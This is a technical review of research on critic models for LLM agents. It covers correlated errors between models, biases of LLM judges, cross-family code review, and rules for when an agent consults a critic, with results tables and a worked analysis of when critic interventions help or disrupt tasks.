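$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 80% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more alike by this measure, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

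They also had nine judges mark other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. If Qwen2.5-7B was no more accurate on written answers than on multiple choice, the judge must have approved at least half of its wrong answers.

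All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. After accounting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. Goel and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, since nobody can yet make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

Shared errors also appear in forecasting, where a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. The correlation was 0.78 when questions whose answers the models might have seen in training were excluded. But part of any correlation like this comes from the events themselves. If two sensible forecasters both give an event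 a 10% chance and it happens, they have the same large error without sharing a false belief.

### Numeric decision models and language-model judges

The decision-model study by Rao and Callison-Burch comes closest to testing whether a language model's judgement improves on a numeric score. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The researchers compared two of these, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges could reason before answering and wrote an explanation with each verdict.

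All the judges assessed the same 5,003 cases, each pairing a text with one written criterion, such as the grammar of a student's essay or whether a chatbot's health advice included a necessary warning. The cases came from nine sets of texts that people had already graded. JEV was significantly more accurate than the language models in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much as JEV.

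Language-model judges can make the same mistakes as decision models, even though the two work very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets graded on ordered levels, 84 cases in all. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these cases, 242 repeated JEV's wrong answer (the 96.0% reported earlier). For the Decider's most confident errors, 218 of 252 verdicts (86.5%) repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 47.9% expected if the errors were independent.

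The expected rates already account for general harshness. For each error, the researchers looked at how often the language model gave the same wrong level to other texts that had the same human grade on the same criterion, so a model that marks every text too low would raise both the expected and observed rates. The observed rate is still higher than expected, which suggests that something about the particular texts misled both kinds of judge.

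The researchers then used their recorded verdicts to simulate a cascade. The decision model answers every case, and its answer stands if its confidence is above a threshold. The other cases go to a language model. The cascade gets more cases right than the language model alone only if, among the confident cases, the decision model is right and the language model wrong more often than the reverse.

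JEV's confidence was informative enough to make this seem promising, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 on six of the seven sets with ordered levels. Yet the cascade gained little:

| Cascade starting with JEV | Largest gain over the best single judge |
|---|---|
| Threshold chosen on separate cases | 1.5 points |
| Best possible threshold, chosen with the answers known | 2.0 points |
| Best possible threshold, with changes to prompting or reasoning effort | 2.7 points |

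With thresholds chosen on separate cases, the cascade did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. On each set with ordered levels, even the best cascade had at most 14 confident cases that JEV got right and the language model got wrong. With each vendor's higher-priced model, no cascade beat the best single judge at either price level by more than 1.7 points. Taking the median verdict of several judges didn't reliably help either.

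The Decider's results on student essays show the same problem. It matched the human grade on 47.1% of cases, and Gemini, the best of the three language models, matched it on 29.8%. Gemini was right on 52.8% of the cases the Decider got right but only 9.4% of those it got wrong, so it was least reliable where a second opinion was needed.

Some of the errors are open to dispute. In 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors on sets with several human graders, the graders disagreed with each other. Nearly half the essay grades also depended on how the researchers rounded an average. The graders may have followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria. If so, all the models lacked the same information, and better instructions might help more than another judge.

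The cascade also tests something narrower than whether a critic adds information to a score. It replaces the decision model's answer with the language model's and never combines the two for one case. It is also compared with the best single judge, which was often a language model. On the full-length dialogues, Gemini clearly improved on JEV's standard setup, scoring 56.9% against 48.6%. Using both produced little further gain. JEV's number still helped save money, since on seven of the nine sets a cascade starting with JEV matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

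The language models agreed with JEV most where its confidence was highest, and in that group they repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of its errors, depending on the set. This is worrying for an agent with a good action score, because a critic that behaves this way would approve most of the agent's confident mistakes and object mainly to actions that a low score had already flagged.

### GitHub's Rubber Duck

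GitHub's command-line coding agent already includes a critic from another model family, called Rubber Duck. It reviews the agent's plans, code and tests and reports problems, and the main agent decides what to do about them. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic comes from a different model family because it is then less likely to share the agent's blind spots, and the user effectively gets "two independent perspectives". The studies above support the claim about blind spots much better than the claim of independence.

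GitHub tested the feature on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems from real projects, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and GPT-5.4 as the critic. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take at least 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. In one case the critic found a loop that kept overwriting the same entry, which would have silently dropped three of four categories from every search.

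The first figure sounds larger than the others partly because it is a share of a gap. If Opus solved 4 percentage points more problems than Sonnet, closing 74.7% of the gap would mean solving about 3 points more. GitHub didn't give the models' scores, so readers can't work out the actual gain in points.

GitHub didn't test its Sonnet agent with a critic from Sonnet's own family, so the gain from adding a GPT-5.4 critic may come from having any second review. It also didn't report how GPT-5.4 does alone. If GPT-5.4 alone solves more problems than the pair, a developer would do better to make it the agent. GitHub has since added Claude critics for GPT agents and upgraded the critic for Claude agents to GPT-5.5, again without these comparisons.

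Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, ran both on a different task. They gave 116 medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The reviewer read the problem and the first draft and had to return a final program without running any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
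|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score by 18.1 points, from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5's review of its own work raised it by 12.9. A GitHub-style test would have measured only the first gain. GPT-5.5 solved six more problems with Claude's review than with its own, a difference that could reflect Claude's greater skill as easily as its different training. Claude alone did slightly better than the pair, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem against $0.44).

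In the reverse pairing, GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs and fixed only 3 failing ones. In one of the 13, it replaced a correct method for finding a running median with a rewrite that failed. The instructions may have contributed to this, because the reviewer always had to submit a program and never decided separately whether to change the draft. These results therefore apply more to a critic that can replace the agent's work than to one that only comments, as Rubber Duck does.

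Self-review helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude. This fits Lu and colleagues' explanation that models gain less from another check if they already check their work. Claude took 86 seconds to write a draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude may have used the extra time to find mistakes that a reviewer would otherwise have caught.

There is some direct evidence that a critic from a different model family finds different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Separate reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of the errors they found, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models.

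Song also ran a comparison that could show whether the benefit comes from using a different reviewer or a better one. On the material with complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors, so they may differ from the mistakes it makes without noticing. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and no person checked the matches.

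*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used coding agents' own mistakes instead. Ten recent models each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations, 109 written by each of the ten. For each wrong implementation, they also reviewed a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were stricter, but rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Each reviewer accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 4–19% of the pairs.

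The reviewers accepted correct code at most 15 percentage points more often than wrong code, though more information about each project might have helped them. If half of an agent's code were correct, a reviewer that accepted 95% of the correct code and 80% of the wrong code would have a verifier gain of about 4 points.

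## Rules for consulting the critic and overriding the score

Whether a critic helps or hurts an agent depends largely on when the agent calls it and how much its verdict counts against the action score. Even a good critic can lead to worse decisions if it is used badly, while one only slightly better than guessing can still help. The earliest rules gave each candidate action two numbers and combined them. Later rules let the critic replace an action, or had the agent call the critic only when the score was inconclusive.

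### Multiplying or adding two numbers

SayCan is a robot-control system built at Google. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a robot a set of learned skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. To carry out an instruction, the system repeats four steps:

1. For every skill, compute the probability a language model gives to that skill's description as the next step.
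2. Use a learned value function to estimate the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current position.
3. Multiply the two probabilities and run the skill with the largest product.
4. Add that skill to the prompt and repeat until the top choice is "done".

Suppose the instruction is to bring an apple and no apple is in view. The language model might give "pick up the apple" a probability of 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3. If the value function gives the two skills 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple first. If either number is near zero, the product is small, which can rule out the skill.

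SayCan's second opinion was a number rather than a language model's judgement, and it drew on the robot's camera, which the language model couldn't see. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters accepted 84% of the plans made by multiplying this number by the language model's probabilities, and 67% of those made with the probabilities alone. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, where raters accepted 64% of the plans made with the number and 18% of those made without it.

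If the value and the probability are added, a high value can make up for a low probability, but the developer must choose a weight because the two may be on different scales. Retrospex (2024) brought learned values to text agents by using a small critic, trained on past attempts, to re-score the candidate actions at every step.

### Shifting the agent's probabilities

LAC (LLM-based Actor-Critic), the method from Dong and colleagues, replaces the learned value with a language model's judgement. At each step it works as follows:

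1. Sample several candidate actions from the agent and record their probabilities $\pi(a)$.
2. Predict the next few steps after each action, and compute $Q(a)$ from the critic's probabilities for "GOOD" and "BAD".
3. Run the action with the largest value of $\pi(a)\,e^{\alpha Q(a)}$.

The constant $\alpha$ sets the critic's weight. When $\alpha$ is zero, the rule always selects the agent's preferred action. When $\alpha$ is very large, it selects the candidate with the highest $Q$, as *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* does with its learned values. Even then, the agent has some influence because it supplies the candidates.

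Dong and colleagues derive the formula from an optimisation problem. They look for new probabilities $\pi'$ that give a high average $Q$ without moving too far from the agent's original ones:

$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[Q(a)]-\frac{1}{\alpha}D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)$$

The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The solution is proportional to $\pi(a)\,e^{\alpha Q(a)}$.

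Since $Q$ is the logarithm of the critic's odds, setting $\alpha$ to 1 multiplies the agent's probability by those odds. In the apple task, the agent gave the cabinet 0.47 and the countertop 0.43. If the critic gives "GOOD" a probability of 0.5 for the cabinet and 0.6 for the countertop, the odds are 1 and 1.5. The products are 0.47 and 0.645, so the countertop wins. If the agent had preferred the cabinet by 0.80 to 0.10, the countertop would need odds more than eight times as high. In general, action $b$ beats the agent's favourite $a$ when

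$$\alpha\,[Q(b)-Q(a)]>\log\pi(a)-\log\pi(b)$$

The more strongly the agent prefers an action, the more strongly the critic must disagree to change it.

In Dong and colleagues' data, LAC tended to follow whichever of the agent and the critic was more confident. When it followed the agent, the agent's top two log-probabilities differed by 0.34 on average and the critic's top two values by 0.06. When it followed the critic, the agent's gap was 0.21 and the critic's was 0.34. The formula largely guarantees this, so the figures don't show that the more confident side was right. The ablations provide better evidence, since the agent's probabilities and the critic's values each did worse alone than together.

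Multiplication also treats the critic's verdict as new evidence. If the critic only repeats the agent's judgement, multiplication counts that judgement twice, which leaves the top action unchanged but increases its lead. When LAC's agent and critic agreed, the average lead grew from 0.49 to 0.74. Some of that extra confidence may be unjustified if the two share errors.

### Overriding below a threshold

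In LLM-Cave, Li and colleagues replace the agent's move with the critic's unless the critic rates the agent's move above 0.7, regardless of the action score. The critic doesn't rate its own suggestion, so a move rated 0.65 can be replaced by a worse one. Rating both moves and keeping the higher-rated one would fix this with little extra work.

With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and critic, success rose from 66 to 76 of 150 runs (44.0% to 50.7%), while token use nearly doubled. The 95% interval for the gain is roughly −5 to +18 percentage points, so the critic may have made no difference to success.

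Li and colleagues also tried a method without a critic, in which the agent writes down its guesses about where the dangers are and carries them into the next step. This raised o1-mini's success rate from 65.3% to 78.7% and used 70% more tokens, though they say it helped GPT-4o-mini less. A critic should therefore be compared with other uses of the same tokens.

### Consulting only when the score is ambiguous

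Park and colleagues' method, SAG (Self-improving Agent with Gated critique), calls the critic only when the agent's probabilities leave the choice unclear. It starts from the shares $q(a)$ that the agent gives to the candidate actions and computes two measures. The first is normalised entropy:

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log|A|}\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of candidate actions. The result is 0 when one action has the entire share and 1 when all actions are equally likely. The second measure is the margin between the top two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$:

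$$m=\log q(a_1)-\log q(a_2)$$

The gate combines them:

$$S=\bar H+\mathbf{1}[m<\delta]$$

The last term is 1 if the margin is below the threshold $\delta$ and 0 otherwise. The algorithm is then:

1. Let the agent write its reasoning, then compute $q(a)$ for every candidate action.
2. Compute $S$.
3. If $S$ is no higher than a second threshold, $\tau$, run the agent's top action.
4. Otherwise, show the critic the situation, the agent's reasoning and the candidate actions, and run the action it suggests. If that action isn't valid, run the agent's top action.

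Park and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.2 and $\tau$ to 0.4. A near-tie adds 1 to $S$, so it always triggers a consultation. The gate therefore calls the critic if normalised entropy is above 0.4 or if the top action is less than about 1.22 times as likely as the second.

For the four candidate actions in the apple example, with shares of 0.47, 0.43, 0.06 and 0.04, the sum is 0.355 + 0.363 + 0.169 + 0.129, or about 1.015. Dividing by log 4, which is 1.386, gives a normalised entropy of 0.73. The margin is log(0.47/0.43), or 0.09, which is below 0.2, so $S$ is 1.73 and the agent consults the critic. The table compares this with two more confident choices:

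| Shares of the four actions | Normalised entropy | Margin | S | Consult? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47, 0.43, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 1.73 | yes |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.51 | 2.08 | 0.51 | yes |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.31 | 2.89 | 0.31 | no |

In the real apple episode, normalised entropy was only 0.21, though the top two actions were almost tied. ALFWorld offers many more than four commands, up to 50 according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024). An even split between two actions has a normalised entropy of 0.5 when there are four candidates but only 0.18 when there are 50. Without the margin term, the gate would miss many near-ties.

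### The value of a consultation

Park and colleagues justify the gate with the value of information, the improvement a decision-maker can expect from learning something before acting. If $\Delta$ is the improvement from calling the critic in situation $z$, and $c$ is the cost of the call in the same units, the agent should consult when $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid z]>c$. They approximate the expected improvement as

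$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid z]\approx\rho\,\gamma\,p$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent's action is wrong, $\rho$ is the chance that the critic corrects a wrong action, and $\gamma$ is the average gain from a correction. Consulting then pays when $p>c/(\rho\gamma)$.

They set $p$ to $1-q(a_1)$, which assumes that the shares are calibrated, and prove that low entropy then implies a low risk of error. They also show that if the right action is one of the top two, the chance that the first is wrong is $1/(1+e^m)$, or 45% at a margin of 0.2. But if the shares are calibrated, the top action's share already gives $p$ exactly, so a developer who trusted that assumption wouldn't need the entropy. The case for the gate therefore depends mainly on how well it works in practice.

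The approximation also leaves out the harm from overturning a right action. Let $h$ be the chance that the critic replaces a right action with a wrong one, and $\lambda$ the average loss when it does. The corrected expression is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid z]\approx\rho\,\gamma\,p-h\,\lambda\,(1-p)$$

and the agent should consult when

$$p>\frac{c+h\lambda}{\rho\gamma+h\lambda}$$

Suppose the critic corrects half of wrong actions and overturns a fifth of right ones. Each correction raises the chance of finishing the task by 30 percentage points, and each overturned right action lowers it by the same amount. In the apple example, $p$ is 0.53 and a consultation is worth 8.0 − 2.8, or about 5 points. If the top action has a share of 0.90, $p$ is 0.10 and the consultation is worth 1.5 − 5.4, or about −4 points, whereas the original formula gives +1.5. Even if the critic costs nothing, the agent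 should consult it only when the chance of error is above 29%.

In Park and colleagues' main comparison, a critic consulted at every step did much worse than a gated one, even though under the original formula consulting at every step could waste tokens but never lower success. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* also found that interventions can disrupt runs that would have succeeded.

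In standard decision theory, free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, because they can ignore it. SAG lacks this protection because it runs whatever valid action the critic suggests. LAC weighs the critic's judgement against the agent's preference, but calls the critic at every step. A developer could use SAG's gate to decide when to consult the critic and LAC's formula to decide whether to switch actions, though neither study tests this combination.

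The gate also can't help when the agent is confidently wrong, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't estimate $\rho$ or $h$ for the critic in use either. *Value of Information* (2026) avoids hand-set thresholds in a related problem, deciding when an agent should ask its user a question. Its method weighs the expected benefit of the answer against the user's effort. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched or beat the best manually tuned methods.

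### SAG's results on ALFWorld

Park and colleagues' main tests used Qwen2.5-7B on 134 ALFWorld tasks:

| Version | Success | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 33.0% | 50,000 |
| Critic at every step | 62.0% | 282,000 |
| Gate with entropy only | 74.6% | 52,000 |
| Gate with margin only | 77.6% | 51,000 |
| Full gate | 78.3% | 56,000 |

The full gate beat the margin alone by 0.7 percentage points, or about one task, so the simpler rule may be just as good.

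The versions with no critic, with a critic at every step and with the full gate all train the agent as they go. After each successful episode, the program stores every situation and the action taken, including actions the critic chose. After every ten successes, it fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original agent on all the stored data, but leaves the critic unchanged. Each task counts towards the results only once, before the agent trains on it. With the full gate, success rose from 71.0% in the early tasks to 83.0% in the late ones, while critic calls fell from 2.85 to 1.10 per episode.

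Two controls help separate the effect of training from that of the critic. A ReAct agent with the same training but no critic completed 30.2% of tasks, so training alone doesn't explain the gain. LAC completed 61.2% without the training and 74.2% with it. The trained LAC was only 4.1 points below SAG, but it used 341,000 tokens per episode, about six times as many as SAG.

The evidence that constant critique lowers success is less certain than the main table suggests. In an appendix, Park and colleagues report 74.8% success for an always-on critic with the same model, compared with 62.0% in the main table, and they don't explain the difference. The higher figure would reduce the gate's advantage to 3.5 points, or about five tasks. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the advantage was only 1 point. The gate used far fewer tokens in every case.

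A test without training shows more clearly what the gated critic adds. The untrained agent completed 24.6% of tasks alone and 72.3% with the gated critic. On 140 other tasks, the figures were 25.7% and 70.7%. Most of the gain therefore comes from changing actions during the task rather than from training on them afterwards.

How much the critic helps also depends on the agent. Park and colleagues ran ReAct, Retrospex, LAC and SAG with three models on ALFWorld:

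| Model | ReAct | Retrospex | LAC | SAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 70.2% | 61.2% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 22.4% | 44.0% | 63.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.6% | 20.2% | 41.8% | 53.2% |

SAG gained 53.7 points over ReAct with Qwen but 11.5 with Llama, and part of each gain comes from training. With Llama, both methods that use a critic at every step did worse than using no critic. Dong and colleagues had reported that LAC beat ReAct with all four models they tried, including the slightly older Llama-3-8B, so neither study's result should be taken as a general rule.

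### A critic with the same weights, or just more reasoning

In these tests, SAG's agent and critic were the same model with different prompts. If the critic had just repeated the agent's judgment, it would have suggested the agent's own top action, and success wouldn't have changed. Success did change, so a critic with the same weights as the agent doesn't have to repeat its judgment, at least when the critic is given a different task.

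The critic's prompt also contains useful advice that the agent's prompt lacks. It tells the critic to check that the agent is after the right object and hasn't already searched an empty place or repeated a failed action. A 3-billion-parameter critic raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate to 76.9%, although the smaller model completed only 21.6% of tasks when acting alone. The critic evidently didn't need to be better at the tasks than the agent, and may have been making checks that the agent could have made itself.

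To find out, researchers could have the agent reason again at each ambiguous step, using as many tokens as the critic does, once with its own prompt and once with the critic's checklist added. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this experiment. They also don't test calling the critic at random steps, so they don't show how much the gate's timing matters.

Other comparisons show only that extra tokens alone aren't enough. With Qwen2.5-7B, a debate between several agents used 389,000 tokens per episode and completed 31.3% of tasks, and Reflexion completed 40.3% even with three attempts. But CER, which uses a model's own confidence to select or combine its outputs, completed 60.5% without a separate critic, close to the 62.0% in the main table for a critic at every step. None of these methods concentrates its extra reasoning on ambiguous steps, so the study doesn't rule out that doing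 so would match SAG's gain.

Qwen2.5-14B completed 77.2% of tasks without a critic. This suggests that the 7-billion-parameter version had a specific weakness that a short check could fix, and that the gain may not carry over to stronger agents. SAG completed 82.1% of tasks with the 14-billion-parameter model as both agent and critic.

### Whether models can decide when to consult

SAG uses a formula to decide when to call the critic. A developer could instead let the agent decide when to ask for help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this choice sensibly.

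Seven open-weight models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could answer alone or consult an expert whose accuracy was stated. A correct answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong answer earned 0. Consulting the expert also incurred a fixed penalty and a penalty for waiting. The researchers varied the expert's accuracy and the penalties across 54 conditions.

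They compared the models' choices with a fixed rule based on expected scores:

$$\text{consult if } z<a_H-c_0-w$$

Here $z$ is the model's confidence in its own answer, $a_H$ is the expert's accuracy, $c_0$ is the fee and $w$ is the waiting charge. If the expert is 80% accurate and the fee and waiting charge total 0.2, the model should consult the expert when its confidence is below 60%. The researchers took $z$ from the model's answer probabilities in a separate prompt and calibrated it on other questions.

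Unlike SAG's approximation, this rule accounts for the harm done when an expert's wrong answer replaces the model's right one. If the expert is equally accurate whether or not the model is right, then $\rho=a_H$ and $h=1-a_H$. With each gain or loss worth one point, the corrected expression becomes $a_H(1-z)-(1-a_H)z=a_H-z$.

The models' choices were far from the rule:

| | Expected-score rule | Seven models |
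|---|---|---|
| Change in consulting when the waiting charge rises from 0 to 0.1 | −15.6 to −10.1 points | −0.6 to +14.4 points |
| Change when a free expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% | +42.0 to +72.4 points | −4.3 to +5.6 points |
| Share of questions on which the model consults at a waiting charge of 1.5 | 0% | 20.8% to 94.1% |

With a waiting penalty of 1.5, even a correct expert answer scores −0.5 or less, while the model's own wrong answer scores 0. Consulting the expert therefore always scores lower than answering, however unsure the model is. All seven models still consulted the expert. In a broader test of 46 models, 16 clearly consulted on more than half the questions at that penalty.

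The models consulted more often when they were less confident. Their main difficulty was weighing accuracy against cost. All seven could almost always pick the larger of two numbers, but when given the accuracies and the cost, they chose the option with the higher expected score only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Giving them both expected scores raised their results to between 83.4% and 99.7%.

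In a test with three models, adding a table of expected scores to a real question lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points. By contrast, *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that explicit costs and benefits helped agents make better decisions in question answering and a simplified coding task. The researchers also switched off the seven models' reasoning mode and read each choice from the first token, so models that can work through the arithmetic may do better.

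You et al. also trained three of the models to make better choices. This cut the average points lost through poor decisions by 59% to 87%, but the models became less consistent across conditions where consulting had the same expected score.

Scores also rose when a separate program, instead of the model, chose between the model's answer and the expert's. Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions, with Qwen3-32B as the expert. The researchers kept every answer fixed and changed only the method of choosing. The program, which applied the expected-score rule, earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices.

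A simpler rule did at least as well, even though it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in each answer and so didn't try to identify the hard questions. The gain evidently came from taking costs into account, not from the action score. Before building a gate like SAG's, a developer should check that it beats a rule that either always consults the critic or never does, depending on the price.

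## What happens to the agent when a critic interrupts it

When a critic overrides one step of a long task, the agent has to carry on from there, often with a warning or an undone action in its history. The agent may correct a mistake, but it may also drop a plan that was working or use up its remaining steps on needless checks.

### Recovered and disrupted tasks

Vasudev and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, measured both effects by running agents on the same tasks with and without a critic. Each task falls into one of four groups:

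| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without it** | A | C (recovered) |
| **Succeeds without it** | B (disrupted) | D |

The agent completes B + D tasks without the critic and C + D with it, so over N tasks the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Let $p$ be the failure rate without the critic, (A + C)/N. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that become successes, C/(A + C). The disruption rate $d$ is the share of successes that become failures, B/(B + D). Then C is $prN$ and B is $(1-p)dN$, which gives

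$$\Delta\text{Success}=pr-(1-p)d$$

The critic helps when this is above zero, that is, when

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

The formula resembles the one for the value of a consultation, but it counts whole tasks, so it includes everything the agent does after the interruption.

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so interrupting the agent helps on average only if its failure rate is above 0.56/0.68, or about 82%. The agent's failure rate was above that threshold. Recoveries should add about 10.7 percentage points to its success rate and disruptions should subtract about 6.2, for an expected gain of about 4.5 points.

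If an agent fails only 40% of its tasks, with the same two rates as before, the change is 4.8 − 33.6, a loss of about 29 points. The critic is just as accurate, but the agent has far more successes to lose. This calculation assumes that $r$ and $d$ stay the same on easier tasks, which they may not. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026), a review of 348 studies, makes the same point about the formula.

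Vasudev and colleagues describe the gains on ALFWorld as cases in which $d/r$ is below 1, but in the pilot $d/r$ is about 4.7, and it is the ratio of the counts, B/C, that is below 1. The pilot's percentages fit three runs of the 50 tasks in which the agent alone succeeded 16 times and failed 134 times, and the critic disrupted 9 of the successes and recovered 16 of the failures. A success was nearly five times as likely to be disrupted as a failure was to be recovered, but the critic still recovered more attempts than it disrupted because there were so many more failures. If those are the counts, the disruption rate is estimated from only 16 attempts. Its 95% interval is roughly 33% to 77%, which gives a threshold between 73% and 87%.

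The condition is harder for a strong agent to meet. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks benefits from interruption only if the recovery rate is more than nine times the disruption rate.

### The same critic with three agents

The critic in this study was a 0.6-billion-parameter model that Vasudev and colleagues trained on 7,636 steps from HotPotQA and GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that can require web browsing and other tools. The critic returned a probability that the attempt would fail, but no reasons. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94.

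When the probability exceeded 0.6, a program intervened in one of two ways. It either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning that it might lead to failure. Agents could take 15 actions per task, and the design allowed three interventions. The researchers tried each method with raw and with calibrated probabilities, making four versions in all:

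| Benchmark | Agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
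| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, MiniMax lost about 26 points even with its best version, while GLM's best version left its score unchanged. With raw probabilities, the critic interrupted GLM nearly as often as MiniMax (2.50 versus 2.78 times per task), so the two agents evidently responded very differently to similar treatment.

Agents also differ in how well they cope when a user steps in. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), users edited the code while agents worked on it, which lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 1.8 points and MiniMax M2.7's by 13.8. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that larger web agents could adjust after a late change to the request, while smaller ones tended to get stuck on what they had already done. A user's new request is different from a critic's objection, but the agent has to fit either one into a half-finished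 plan.

The GAIA results are less certain because the study used only 30 tasks. With three runs, it could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more. MiniMax's loss of at least 30 points is well beyond that, but the losses for the other two agents are not.

The only clear gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld with added warnings and raw probabilities. Vasudev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 but treat the result as a sign of direction, because it is smaller than the 4 points the test could reliably detect. It is also the best of four versions. Combining the pilot's recovery and disruption rates with the full set's 94.2% failure rate gives a predicted gain of about 8 points from undoing actions. The actual gain was 1.1 or 2.1 points, so the pilot predicted the direction correctly but not the size, even on the same benchmark.

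### How much a better critic could gain

To see whether the critic's timing mattered, the researchers compared it with simpler rules. These runs used Qwen on HotPotQA and undid the agent's last action:

| When the program intervened | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| When the critic's probability exceeded 0.6 | 51.0% |
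| When the critic's probability exceeded 0.7 | 54.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |

The critic beat random timing by two questions in 100. Vasudev and colleagues conclude from this that most of the harm came from interrupting at all rather than from choosing the wrong moments.

Their own counts suggest that the critic also interrupted at the wrong moments. In one HotPotQA run, 78 of the 100 questions drew at least three interventions. Qwen had answered 58 correctly on its own, so the critic must have interrupted it on at least 36 questions that it could get right. An AUROC of 0.98 for this agent is compatible with that many false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A critic that interrupts most attempts will look much like a rule that interrupts at random.

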